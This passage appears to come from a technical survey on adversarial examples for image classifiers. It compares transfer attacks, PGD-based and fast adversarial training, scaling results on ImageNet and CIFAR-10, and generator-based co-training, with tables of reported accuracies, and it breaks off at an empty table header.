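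By 2019, attackers no longer needed defended surrogates. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, compared the image regions that different networks rely on. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions and defended networks on different ones, so a perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary network would miss what a defended one was using. Their solution was to look for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for each copy would be slow, but they showed that blurring the gradient of the unshifted image has nearly the same effect. They attacked four ordinary networks together at L∞ 16, using 1,000 images from the competition:

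| Attack | Inc-v3-ens3 | Inc-v3-ens4 | IncRes-v2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum with random resizing and padding | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| The same with blurred gradients | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

Of the attacks in the table, FGSM is the most similar to those used in training, and the networks are robust to it. Each improvement to the attack makes it less like the training attacks. The strongest version fooled the competition's winning defence on 82.6% of images and the defence that uses random resizing and padding on 81.4%.

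More recent attacks need fewer surrogates. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports success rates of 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% on the same three networks, with only Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 as surrogates.

The three ensemble-trained networks still resist attacks to some extent at smaller perturbation budgets. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L∞ budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 7.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their most successful combination of methods fooled the three networks on 51.0%, 45.4% and 33.9% of images, and fooled six ordinary convolutional networks on 59% to 91%.

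Part of that difference may come from how closely a network resembles the surrogate. The same attack fooled two transformers, DeiT-S and ConViT-B, on only 30.7% and 22.7% of images. These rates were lower than for any of the ensemble-trained networks, even though Liu and colleagues included the transformers as examples of a different architecture, not as defences.

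## Training on multi-step adversarial examples

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on multi-step adversarial examples and saw no benefit. By 2018, researchers with more hardware had made PGD training work on ImageNet, and the most robust ImageNet classifiers are still trained with versions of it. Most versions use one to three attack steps, because each step takes a lot of compute and later steps add little. L∞ budgets in this section are on the 0 to 255 scale unless another scale is given.

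### What each attack step costs

Training with a k-step attack takes about k + 1 forward-backward passes per update (k for the attack and one for the weights), compared with one for ordinary training. The table applies this rule to ImageNet. An epoch is one run through the training set.

| Attack steps, k | Passes per update | Passes per epoch | Passes in 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 1.28 million | 0.13 billion |
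| 1 | 2 | 2.56 million | 0.26 billion |
| 3 | 4 | 5.12 million | 0.51 billion |
| 10 | 11 | 14.1 million | 1.41 billion |
| 30 | 31 | 39.7 million | 3.97 billion |

If ordinary training takes one day, training with three attack steps takes about four days, and with ten steps about eleven. Actual times can be somewhat longer. Shafahi and colleagues found that training with two-step PGD took 3.46 times as long as a method that needs one pass per update, rather than the 3 times expected from the number of passes.

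The rule also gives the trade-off between attack steps and epochs. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained many of their models for 50 epochs with a two-step attack, which takes 150 passes per image. The same computation would cover 75 epochs with one step or 37.5 epochs with three.

### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported the first PGD training on ImageNet. Training an Inception-v3 took about six days on 53 machines with one P100 GPU each. Each attack targeted a wrong class and took up to ten steps within an L∞ budget of 16.

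Plain PGD training gave disappointing results. The network classified 3.9% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack tried, compared with 1.5% for a network trained by the single-step recipe of 2016. The researchers then added a term to the loss that pulls together the network's logits, its raw class scores, for the clean and perturbed versions of each image. With f(x) for the logits, J for the ordinary adversarial training loss and m for the number of images in a batch, the new loss is:

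$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|_2^2$$

The reasoning was that an ordinary loss only indicates that both versions of an image belong to the same class, not that they are nearly identical. With this term, accuracy under attack rose to 27.9%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) soon refuted the claim in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They attacked the released model with up to 1,000 PGD steps at the same budget. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it output the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Even with the original evaluation code, raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Plots of the loss around individual images were sometimes bumpier than for an undefended network, so the attack needed more steps to succeed than a ten-step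 test had allowed.

The inventors of logit pairing accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models, so the refutation strictly covers only the released model. The objections to the method apply more broadly. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one wrong class, whereas the min-max problem requires training on the perturbation that most raises the loss for the true class. A defence that resists only targeted attacks is also weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks, because an untargeted attack only has to reach the nearest wrong class.

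### Feature denoising

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) got much better results from PGD training itself. They used a 30-step targeted attack with an L∞ bound of 16 and trained only on perturbed images, whereas earlier ImageNet recipes had mixed in clean ones. Training on 128 V100 GPUs took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 for ResNet-152.

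They also changed the network. A perturbation that is barely visible in the image can cause strong activity in the feature maps at places with no relevant content, and the disturbance grows from layer to layer. Xie and colleagues therefore inserted four blocks that smooth the features. The best version replaces the feature at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} w(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

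The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and C(x) normalises the weights. Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block adds the smoothed features to its input, and a small trainable layer controls the mixture. Removing that layer lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and removing the connection that carries the input forward caused training to fail.

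| Network | Clean accuracy | Under 10 steps | Under 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, PGD training | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| The same with denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The blocks add about three points in every column. Most of the improvement over logit pairing therefore came from the training, though the two systems also differ in architecture and implementation. Blocks with as many extra parameters but no smoothing helped less, so network size alone does not explain the gain. The blocks made no significant difference in ordinary training on clean images.

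Both networks lose about 13 points of accuracy between 10 and 2,000 attack steps, so a short attack can substantially overstate robustness. The decline levels off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, unlike that of the logit-pairing model, whose accuracy collapsed.

Xie and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. They used the five best attacks from the NIPS 2017 competition with an L∞ budget of 32. The defence that won the competition with an average accuracy of 95.3% scored 0.04% in this test, partly because the budget was at least twice the competition's. The PGD-trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1% without denoising and 49.5% with a denoising block after every residual block.

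The white-box figures above are not comparable with current results at L∞ 4. They were measured with a perturbation budget four times as large, but against attacks that target a random class, which are much easier to resist.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues removed the extra passes by using each one twice. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Their method, "free" adversarial training, updates the weights and the perturbation together:

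1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Use the weight gradient to update the network.
3. Move the perturbation by ε in the direction of the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat with the same batch until it has had m passes, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 4, for example, 23 epochs take as many passes as 92 ordinary epochs. The perturbation is always slightly out of date because the network changes after every step of the attack.

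Shafahi and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on four P100 GPUs. At L∞ 2, the choice of m had these effects:

| Passes per batch, m | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

Going from two passes to four increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Beyond four, both measures fall, probably because training returns to each image too few separate times.

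Free training is faster than two-step PGD training but produces a less accurate classifier. On ResNet-50 at L∞ 4, free training gave 31.8% accuracy under the same attack and 60.2% on clean images, compared with 36.3% and 64.1% for PGD training. Using a larger network makes up most of the difference. Free training of ResNet-152 reached 36.0% under attack and 64.4% on clean images. It took about 2.4 times as long as free training of ResNet-50, while PGD training of ResNet-50 took 3.46 times as long.

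### Fast adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack never started from the clean image. They added a random start to single-step FGSM. Each value of the perturbation starts at a random number between −ε and ε, moves by 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and is clipped back to that range. This takes two passes per update, the same as the single-step training that failed in 2016.

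Tramèr and colleagues' random first step may have failed because it changed every value by either nothing or the full ε, so the network never trained on changes in between. With the new start and a budget of 8, the change to a value whose gradient is positive can begin at −8 and end at 2, or begin at −3 and end at 7. Any change that starts above −2 ends at the limit of 8. About 62% of values therefore reach the limit, and the rest fall short of it by varying amounts.

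Wong and colleagues also borrowed general methods for speeding up training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, half-precision arithmetic, and small images in the early epochs. They compared their method with free training on a ResNet-50, using four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, and measured accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

| Method | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Hours |
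|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 4 | 2 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| Fast | 2 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |
| Fast | 4 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |

Accuracy under attack is about the same, but clean accuracy is 3.5 to 5 points lower for the fast networks. Part of the difference in training time comes from half-precision arithmetic, which would cut free training to 38.8 hours.

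Wong and colleagues describe fast training as being as effective as PGD training, but their evidence is mixed. For small MNIST networks, an exact solver proved that 96.8% of images were safe at L∞ 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale after fast training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness there was not due to a weak attack. But on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8, seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.1% for fast training. They did not run PGD training on ImageNet.

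Fast training can also fail suddenly. Wong and colleagues call the failure catastrophic overfitting: within a short stretch of training, accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones. Here the network overfits to the single-step attack and loses its robustness to stronger attacks on every image, much like the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. Small changes to the attack decide whether it happens, as these CIFAR-10 results at L∞ 8 show:

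| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

A step of 16 pushes every value to the limit wherever it started, so the training perturbations again contain no intermediate values. Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, since the two failed networks have some of the highest clean accuracies. Wong and colleagues periodically run a PGD attack on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy under the attack collapses. With this early stopping, the network in the first row reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 71.1%.

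### Architecture, pre-training and augmentation

Later gains came mostly from changes to parts of the training recipe other than the attack. Singh and colleagues changed one part at a time while training with a two-step attack at an L∞ radius of 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses.

The table covers two small networks with about 23 to 29 million parameters each. ConvNeXt-T is a modernised convolutional network, and ViT-S is a transformer. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

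| Training | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | 64.2% | 37.6% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| Initial weights from ordinary training | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 72.7% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

Starting adversarial training from an ordinary ImageNet classifier helps, even though that classifier has no robustness. Adversarial training from random weights is hard to optimise and sometimes fails, while a network that can already recognise the images is easier to train in the early stages. The benefit does not depend on extra data, since initial weights from ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times as large, did no better.

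Pre-training also made heavy augmentation possible. Augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by blending two pictures or pasting part of one into another. Earlier researchers had reported that heavy augmentation made adversarial training of transformers and ConvNeXt collapse, and Singh and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained a ConvNeXt from random weights. With pre-trained weights, it added 5.3 points to ConvNeXt-T. ViT-S benefited only with the longer schedule.

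Both networks in the table have a convolutional stem. The stem is the first part of the network and turns pixels into features. The standard ConvNeXt and ViT stems cut the image into separate square patches, while a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually with overlapping filters. After the full recipe, the convolutional stem added 4.1 points for ViT-S but only 0.9 for ConvNeXt-T. Its effect on other norms is much larger.

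Using more attack steps in training raised robust accuracy only slightly. With 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. With 300 epochs, a third step raised its robust accuracy from 49.5% to 50.2% but required a third more computation. An older ResNet-50 of similar size, also trained with a three-step attack but for 100 epochs, has a robust accuracy of 33.2%, so the number of attack steps cannot explain the 17-point gap between the two models.

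### Larger models and more data

Robust accuracy also rises with model size. After 50 epochs with the same recipe, ConvNeXt networks of 29, 50 and 89 million parameters had robust accuracies of 47.5%, 52.4% and 54.4%.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scaled adversarial training much further, to a transformer with a billion parameters and DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, limits computation by training in a long first stage with small images and a weak attack, then a short second stage with full-size images and a three-step attack. In a trial with a mid-sized transformer on ImageNet alone, shrinking the first-stage images from 224 to 112 pixels a side cut computation by 75%. Clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second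 stage, the network trained on small images had only 39.3% accuracy under PGD.

Web images have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL uses a text encoder with fixed weights to turn each caption into a list of numbers, and trains the image network to produce a similar list for the matching image. The attack perturbs each image to make the two lists less similar.

The largest model processed 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels a side, 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336, according to Wang and colleagues' code repository. Training used two attack steps in the first stage and three afterwards. Since an 84-pixel image has about a seventh as many pixels as a 224-pixel one, the whole run is equivalent to roughly 2.4 billion passes at 224 pixels. Singh and colleagues' longest run for an 89-million-parameter ConvNeXt took about 1.3 billion. Most of AdvXL's additional computation therefore comes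 from its much larger network rather than its thousandfold larger dataset.

It is harder to say how much of AdvXL's gain comes from data and how much from model size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 points with ten times as much data and by 13.4 points with ten times as many parameters. Each figure partly includes the other effect, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Models trained on carefully selected images were often more robust than models trained on much larger unfiltered sets.

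The result suggests that model size and data quality matter more than data quantity, but it concerns a different kind of robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues tested ordinarily trained models on visible changes such as coloured masks, weather effects and artistic styles, with no limit on the perturbation. Scale without adversarial training may do little against small perturbations computed from gradients.

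### Results at L∞ 4

AdvXL appears to have the highest robust accuracy reported on ImageNet at L∞ 4 under AutoAttack, at 71.0%, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The previous record was 59.6%. The last column below gives the share of initially correct images that the attacks fool, calculated from the other two percentages.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
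| ResNet-50, three-step training | 25 million | 65.9% | 33.2% | 50% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29 million | 72.7% | 50.2% | 31% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89 million | 75.2% | 56.3% | 25% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 1 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% | 15% |

The Swin-L figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* and were measured on a sample of 1,000 images, so their sampling error is about 1.5 points. The ConvNeXt-L in the same study, which also has nearly 200 million parameters, had 78.8% clean and 60.1% robust accuracy.

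The typical robust model is well below the record. The 30 models that Bunzel examined from RobustBench's ImageNet list, published between 2019 and 2024, have an average robust accuracy of 46.7%. Their highest clean accuracy is 81.5%, so AdvXL's best model is evidently not on the list.

Singh and colleagues found that networks trained on 224-pixel images were slightly more robust when tested on larger versions of the images, without further training. For a ConvNeXt-B trained with two attack steps, increasing the test image size from 224 to 256 pixels raised clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9% and robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. This is surprising, because a larger image gives an L∞ attacker more values to change.

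### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel's 30 adversarially trained models have, on average, 8.5 points lower clean accuracy than the same architectures after ordinary training. The differences range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4, with a median loss of 7.7. The one gain is probably due to how the comparison was made. Bunzel's reference figures for many architectures come from their original training recipes, while newer robust models benefit from pre-training and heavy augmentation. For the same reason, the average may understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy when everything else is equal.

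Clean accuracy falls more in experiments that hold the training recipe fixed. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 had 78.9% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 62.3% after PGD training at L∞ 16. Shafahi and colleagues' ResNet-50 went from 76.0% to 60.2% with free training at L∞ 4.

Better training recipes and larger networks have mostly raised both robust and clean accuracy. AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is slightly higher than the 82.6% median of the ordinary ImageNet models that Bunzel lists, though the best of those reaches 91.0%. The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy is clearest when only the perturbation budget used in training changes. When Singh and colleagues continued training a ConvNeXt-B at L∞ 8 instead of 4, its clean accuracy fell by about four points.

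*Generalist++* tries to reduce the conflict between goals by training a separate copy of the network for each. One copy trains on clean images, another on L∞ perturbations and a third on L2 perturbations. A fourth set of weights holds a running average of the three, and at regular intervals all three copies restart from that average. In the paper's comparisons, the averaged network improves on earlier methods in both clean accuracy and robustness. With three attack steps, one update of all three copies takes nine passes, compared with four for ordinary PGD training.

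### Budgets and norms not used in training

A network trained at one L∞ budget keeps part of its robustness at larger ones. Singh and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-B trained at L∞ 4 with AutoAttack at several budgets:

| L∞ budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

Accuracy falls faster as the attack budget grows, but it does not drop abruptly at the training budget. At L∞ 8, the ConvNeXt-B does slightly better than XCiT-L (28.7%), a larger transformer that other researchers trained at L∞ 8 from the start. Training the ConvNeXt-B for another 25 epochs at L∞ 8 raised its accuracy at that budget only to 33.2%. Universal perturbations usually have an L∞ norm of 10, which is larger than any budget in the table.

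Robustness carries over less reliably to other norms. The usual tests are an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75, both on the 0 to 1 scale. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. If the change is spread evenly over a 224×224 image, each value changes by about 1.3 on the 0 to 255 scale under the L2 budget and about 0.13 under the L1 budget, both well within L∞ 4. But an attacker with the L1 budget can instead turn 75 values from fully dark to fully bright, and training at L∞ 4 never includes changes that large.

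All the networks below trained only on L∞ perturbations.

| Model | L∞ 4 | L2 2 | L1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, three-step training | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

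The two versions of ConvNeXt-T differ in accuracy by less than a point at L∞ 4 and by about ten points under each of the other norms. ViT-B is slightly less robust than ConvNeXt-B under the norm used for training and clearly more robust under the other two. L∞ accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which network is more robust to a different kind of perturbation.

A change to the training recipe can improve robustness under one norm and reduce it under others. Heavy augmentation raised the L∞ accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem from 41.6% to 46.5%, but lowered its L2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% and its L1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%. With a convolutional stem, the same augmentation improved all three. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem matters so much.

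AdvXL has the best results under every norm, but its L2 and L1 scores may slightly overstate its robustness. Its last training stage used 336-pixel images. If the tests did too, the same L2 and L1 budgets were spread over 2.25 times as many values as in the other rows.

Singh and colleagues note that training on several norms at once gives lower accuracy under each norm than training for that norm alone.

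## Training on examples from a perturbation generator

In adversarial training, a generator can replace PGD's search for each image's perturbation. Researchers either train the generator once and add its outputs to the classifier's training data, or alternate between updating the generator and the classifier so that each adapts to the other. Training on a fixed generator's outputs protects a classifier mainly against that generator. Training the two together gives broader robustness, but the evidence comes from small images, and the generators that compare best with PGD also use the classifier's gradients. L∞ budgets in this section are on the 0 to 255 scale unless stated otherwise.

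### Adding a finished generator's outputs

To use a fixed generator, researchers train it against an ordinary classifier, freeze the generator, and then retrain the classifier on clean images and perturbed copies with the correct labels. They can compute all the perturbed copies in advance, but the classifier may simply memorise the generator's patterns.

Ding, Thakur and Li, in *AdvFoolGen*, retrained a VGG-19 in this way on CIFAR-10, using equal numbers of perturbed and clean images. GAP, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, fooled the original network on 82% of images and the retrained one on 8.9%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, retraining lowered GAP's fooling rate on a ResNet-18 from 95.0% to 34.1%. *AdvFoolGen* gives no perturbation budget for GAP in either experiment.

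The perturbations used to attack the retrained networks were probably built for the original ones. On CIFAR-10, the fooling rate of I-FGSM also fell, from 99% to 8.2%, although this attack can compute new gradients for every image and normally defeats a network with so little protection. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a new generator trained on the retrained network would perform.

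Ding and colleagues also built their own generator, which combines each image with random noise and redraws it. Its changes have no norm limit and are easy for people to see. When they retrained the CIFAR-10 network on these images with the original labels, it classified only about 25% of new generated images correctly and became much less accurate on clean images. They therefore gave the network an eleventh class for altered images, and counted an altered image as fooling the network if it landed in any other class.

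The retrained network recognised about 95% of altered test images as belonging to this extra class. Images from the generator at different stages of its training had fooled the network between 68.5% and 78.4% of the time before retraining, and still fooled it between 27.3% and 58.1% of the time afterwards. On TinyImageNet, the range fell from between 95.4% and 97.7% to between 43.1% and 57.2%. A classifier trained on images from one stage of a generator can therefore miss many images from another stage. These rates measure the detection of visibly altered images, so they are not comparable with GAP's.

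Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, compared fixed and changing attacks more directly. They trained some classifiers on a fixed set of adversarial images, made from an undefended network with FGSM, PGD and the least-likely-class attack, and others against a generator that kept learning. The table gives accuracy under white-box ten-step PGD. SVHN is a set of small photographs of house numbers.

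| Dataset | L∞ budget | Fixed adversarial images | Co-trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (0 to 1 scale) | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| SVHN | 0.05 (0 to 1 scale) | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 8 | 11.4% | 44.3% |

The fixed images came from gradient attacks instead of a generator, but they have the same weakness, because they do not change as the classifier's vulnerabilities change during training. Training on fixed images did much better against transfer attacks. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, neither method was consistently better against these attacks.

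### Updating the two networks in turn

Co-training keeps the min-max form of adversarial training but replaces the separate search for each image with a search over the generator's weights, φ. Wang and Yu write the problem as follows, with θ for the classifier's weights, L for its loss and g for the generator's perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \sum_i L(\theta,\,x_i,\,y_i)+\lambda\sum_i L\big(\theta,\,x_i+g_\phi(x_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \|g_\phi(x_i)\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

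The weight λ sets how much the perturbed images count, and Wang and Yu use λ = 1. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch of images and their labels.
2. Compute a perturbation for each image with the generator. Its last layer applies tanh and multiplies by ε, as NAG's does.
3. Hold the classifier fixed and change the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss on the perturbed images. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, K.
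4. Compute the perturbations again with the updated generator.
5. Hold the generator fixed and change the classifier's weights to lower the weighted loss on the clean and perturbed images.

After training, the classifier works alone. The generator has no part in its predictions.

A single generator has to produce perturbations for every image, so it usually raises the loss less than a separate search for each image could. Suppose that pattern P raises the loss to 3.0 on a photograph of a dog and 0.5 on a photograph of a lorry, while pattern Q raises it to 1.0 on the dog and 2.0 on the lorry. Separate searches can use P for the dog and Q for the lorry, for a total loss of 5.0. A generator that outputs the same pattern for every image does best with P, for a total of 3.5. The classifier then trains on the lorry with a loss of only 0.5 and remains vulnerable to Q.

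Once trained, a generator perturbs images without using the classifier's weights, unlike PGD, so Wang and Yu consider it closer to a black-box attacker. They suggest that training against this weaker attack may be a better compromise between robustness and clean accuracy if only black-box attacks matter.

The idea of co-training is older than PGD training. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, alternated one generator update with one classifier update. Their generator receives the gradient of the true class's probability with respect to the pixels, not the image itself, and learns to turn it into a perturbation. It therefore replaces the sign function in FGSM with a trained network. Its loss is:

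$$p_{\text{true}}\big(x+g(\nabla)\big)+c\,\|g(\nabla)\|_2^2$$

The first term falls as the classifier becomes less confident of the true class, and the second penalises large perturbations. If its weight c is too small, the generator makes huge perturbations, and if it is too large, the generator outputs zeros, so the researchers have to search for a suitable value. Perturbation size has no fixed limit, which Lee and colleagues regard as an advantage because some images need much larger perturbations than others before the classifier errs.

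### How much computation a generator saves

A fixed generator saves the most computation because it needs no further training. During co-training, each generator update reduces this saving because it requires a pass through the classifier. Wang and Yu use five generator updates for every classifier update on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 25 on MNIST. With five updates, plus one pass each for the clean and perturbed images, their co-training takes seven passes through the classifier, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD training. Their method for stabilising training adds more. On MNIST, their co-training needs more passes than PGD training.

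Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, measured training times for three generators on CIFAR-10. The first receives only the image. The second also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. The third applies the second generator twice, recomputing the gradient in between. All runs used the same wide ResNet classifier and one RTX 2080 Ti GPU.

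| Training | Seconds per epoch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 107 | 1 |
| Generator, image only | 294 | 2.8 |
| Generator, image and gradient | 618 | 5.8 |
| Generator, image and gradient, two steps | 805 | 7.6 |
| Ten-step PGD | 1,311 | 12.3 |

The generators were therefore 1.6 to 4.5 times as fast as ten-step PGD. Fast adversarial training should be faster than even the image-only generator, because it needs only two passes per update and no second network. Lee and colleagues report that their method took three to four times as long as training with the fast gradient method, the single-step training of the time.

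A generator can also supply more varied perturbations. Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, argue that PGD tends to push images in similar directions and to leave the perturbation at the edge of the budget. Their generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation without using the image. To check how varied its perturbations were, they made 100 perturbed versions of each CIFAR-10 test image at successive stages of training and measured how far each version moved the classifier's features. The average distance shrank as the classifier became more robust, but the spread among the 100 versions persisted, so the generator evidently did not settle on a single pattern.

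### Cycling, overpowering and collapse

Later experiments bear out Tramèr and colleagues' warning that co-training would need careful tuning. Even a very simple min-max problem can fail to settle when the two sides take turns following their gradients. Jiang and colleagues give the example of f(x, y) = xy, where one player changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it. With step size η, one simultaneous update is:

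$$(x,\,y)\ \rightarrow\ (x-\eta y,\ y+\eta x)$$

The solution is (0, 0), but players starting at (1, 0) circle around it. Each update multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 + η², so they never get closer. Co-training could cycle in a similar way if the generator switches to a new pattern whenever the classifier learns the old one, and the classifier then forgets the old one.

The classifier can also overpower the generator. Wang and Yu found that this tended to happen when each network took one step at a time. Training then reached a point where small changes no longer improved the generator, although a longer run of updates would have made it much stronger. The loss on generated examples was low because the generator was weak, much as a low loss in single-step training can result from a masked gradient.

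Their remedy has two parts. The generator takes its five steps on the same batch, which lets it find damaging perturbations for those images before the classifier changes. The classifier's loss also includes a penalty on the squared length of the generator's gradient:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\big\|^2$$

Here F is the min-max objective and γ is 0.01. If the gradient is large, the generator can undo the classifier's progress with a single small step. The penalty steers the classifier away from such states, which reduces zigzagging. The gradient is zero at an exact solution, so the penalty does not move the solutions.

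The clearest failure is Jiang and colleagues' image-only generator. The classifier trained against it had 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.01% accuracy under 20-step PGD at L∞ 0.031 (about 8/255). Wang and Yu's generator also receives only the image, yet their classifier reached 44.3% under ten-step PGD at nearly the same budget. The two studies used different classifiers and attacks. They also balanced training differently, since Jiang and colleagues did not give the generator extra updates on each batch or use the gradient penalty. Jiang and colleagues report that training without gradient information was severely unstable.

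A generator can also collapse to a few patterns, whatever its input. Wang and Yu co-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with generators that received different inputs:

| Generator's input | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, narrow generator | 88.7% | 67.3% | 33.6% |
| Image, wide generator | 89.1% | 67.1% | 33.4% |
| Random numbers | 89.7% | 69.4% | 35.2% |
| Class label | 88.7% | 67.1% | 37.7% |

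A generator that receives only the label can output only ten patterns at any moment, one per class. The classifier trained against it was still the most robust of the four under PGD. The image-fed generators therefore seem to have made little use of the images, or the classifiers benefited mainly from patterns that changed over time. Wang and Yu suggest that the generators behaved alike because their output layers were similar. They also conclude that step sizes and the number of updates affect the result more than the architecture does.

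### Accuracy compared with PGD training

Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with PGD training. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and attacked the classifiers only with the single-step fast gradient method under an L2 limit. Their classifier was more accurate under this attack than one trained with FGSM, whether they computed the perturbations from its own gradients or transferred them from another network. Single-step attacks cannot rule out gradient masking, so these results are weak evidence of robustness.

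The method's effect on clean images is better established. Averaged over 50 runs, clean accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100. FGSM training raised it by less than one percentage point on each dataset. The classifier was small and had no other protection against overfitting, which left more room for improvement. Strong adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the gain suggests that the perturbations were mild.

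Wang and Yu ran PGD training alongside co-training, using the same ten-step attack for training and testing. The L∞ budgets for CIFAR are again about 8.

| Dataset and classifier | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
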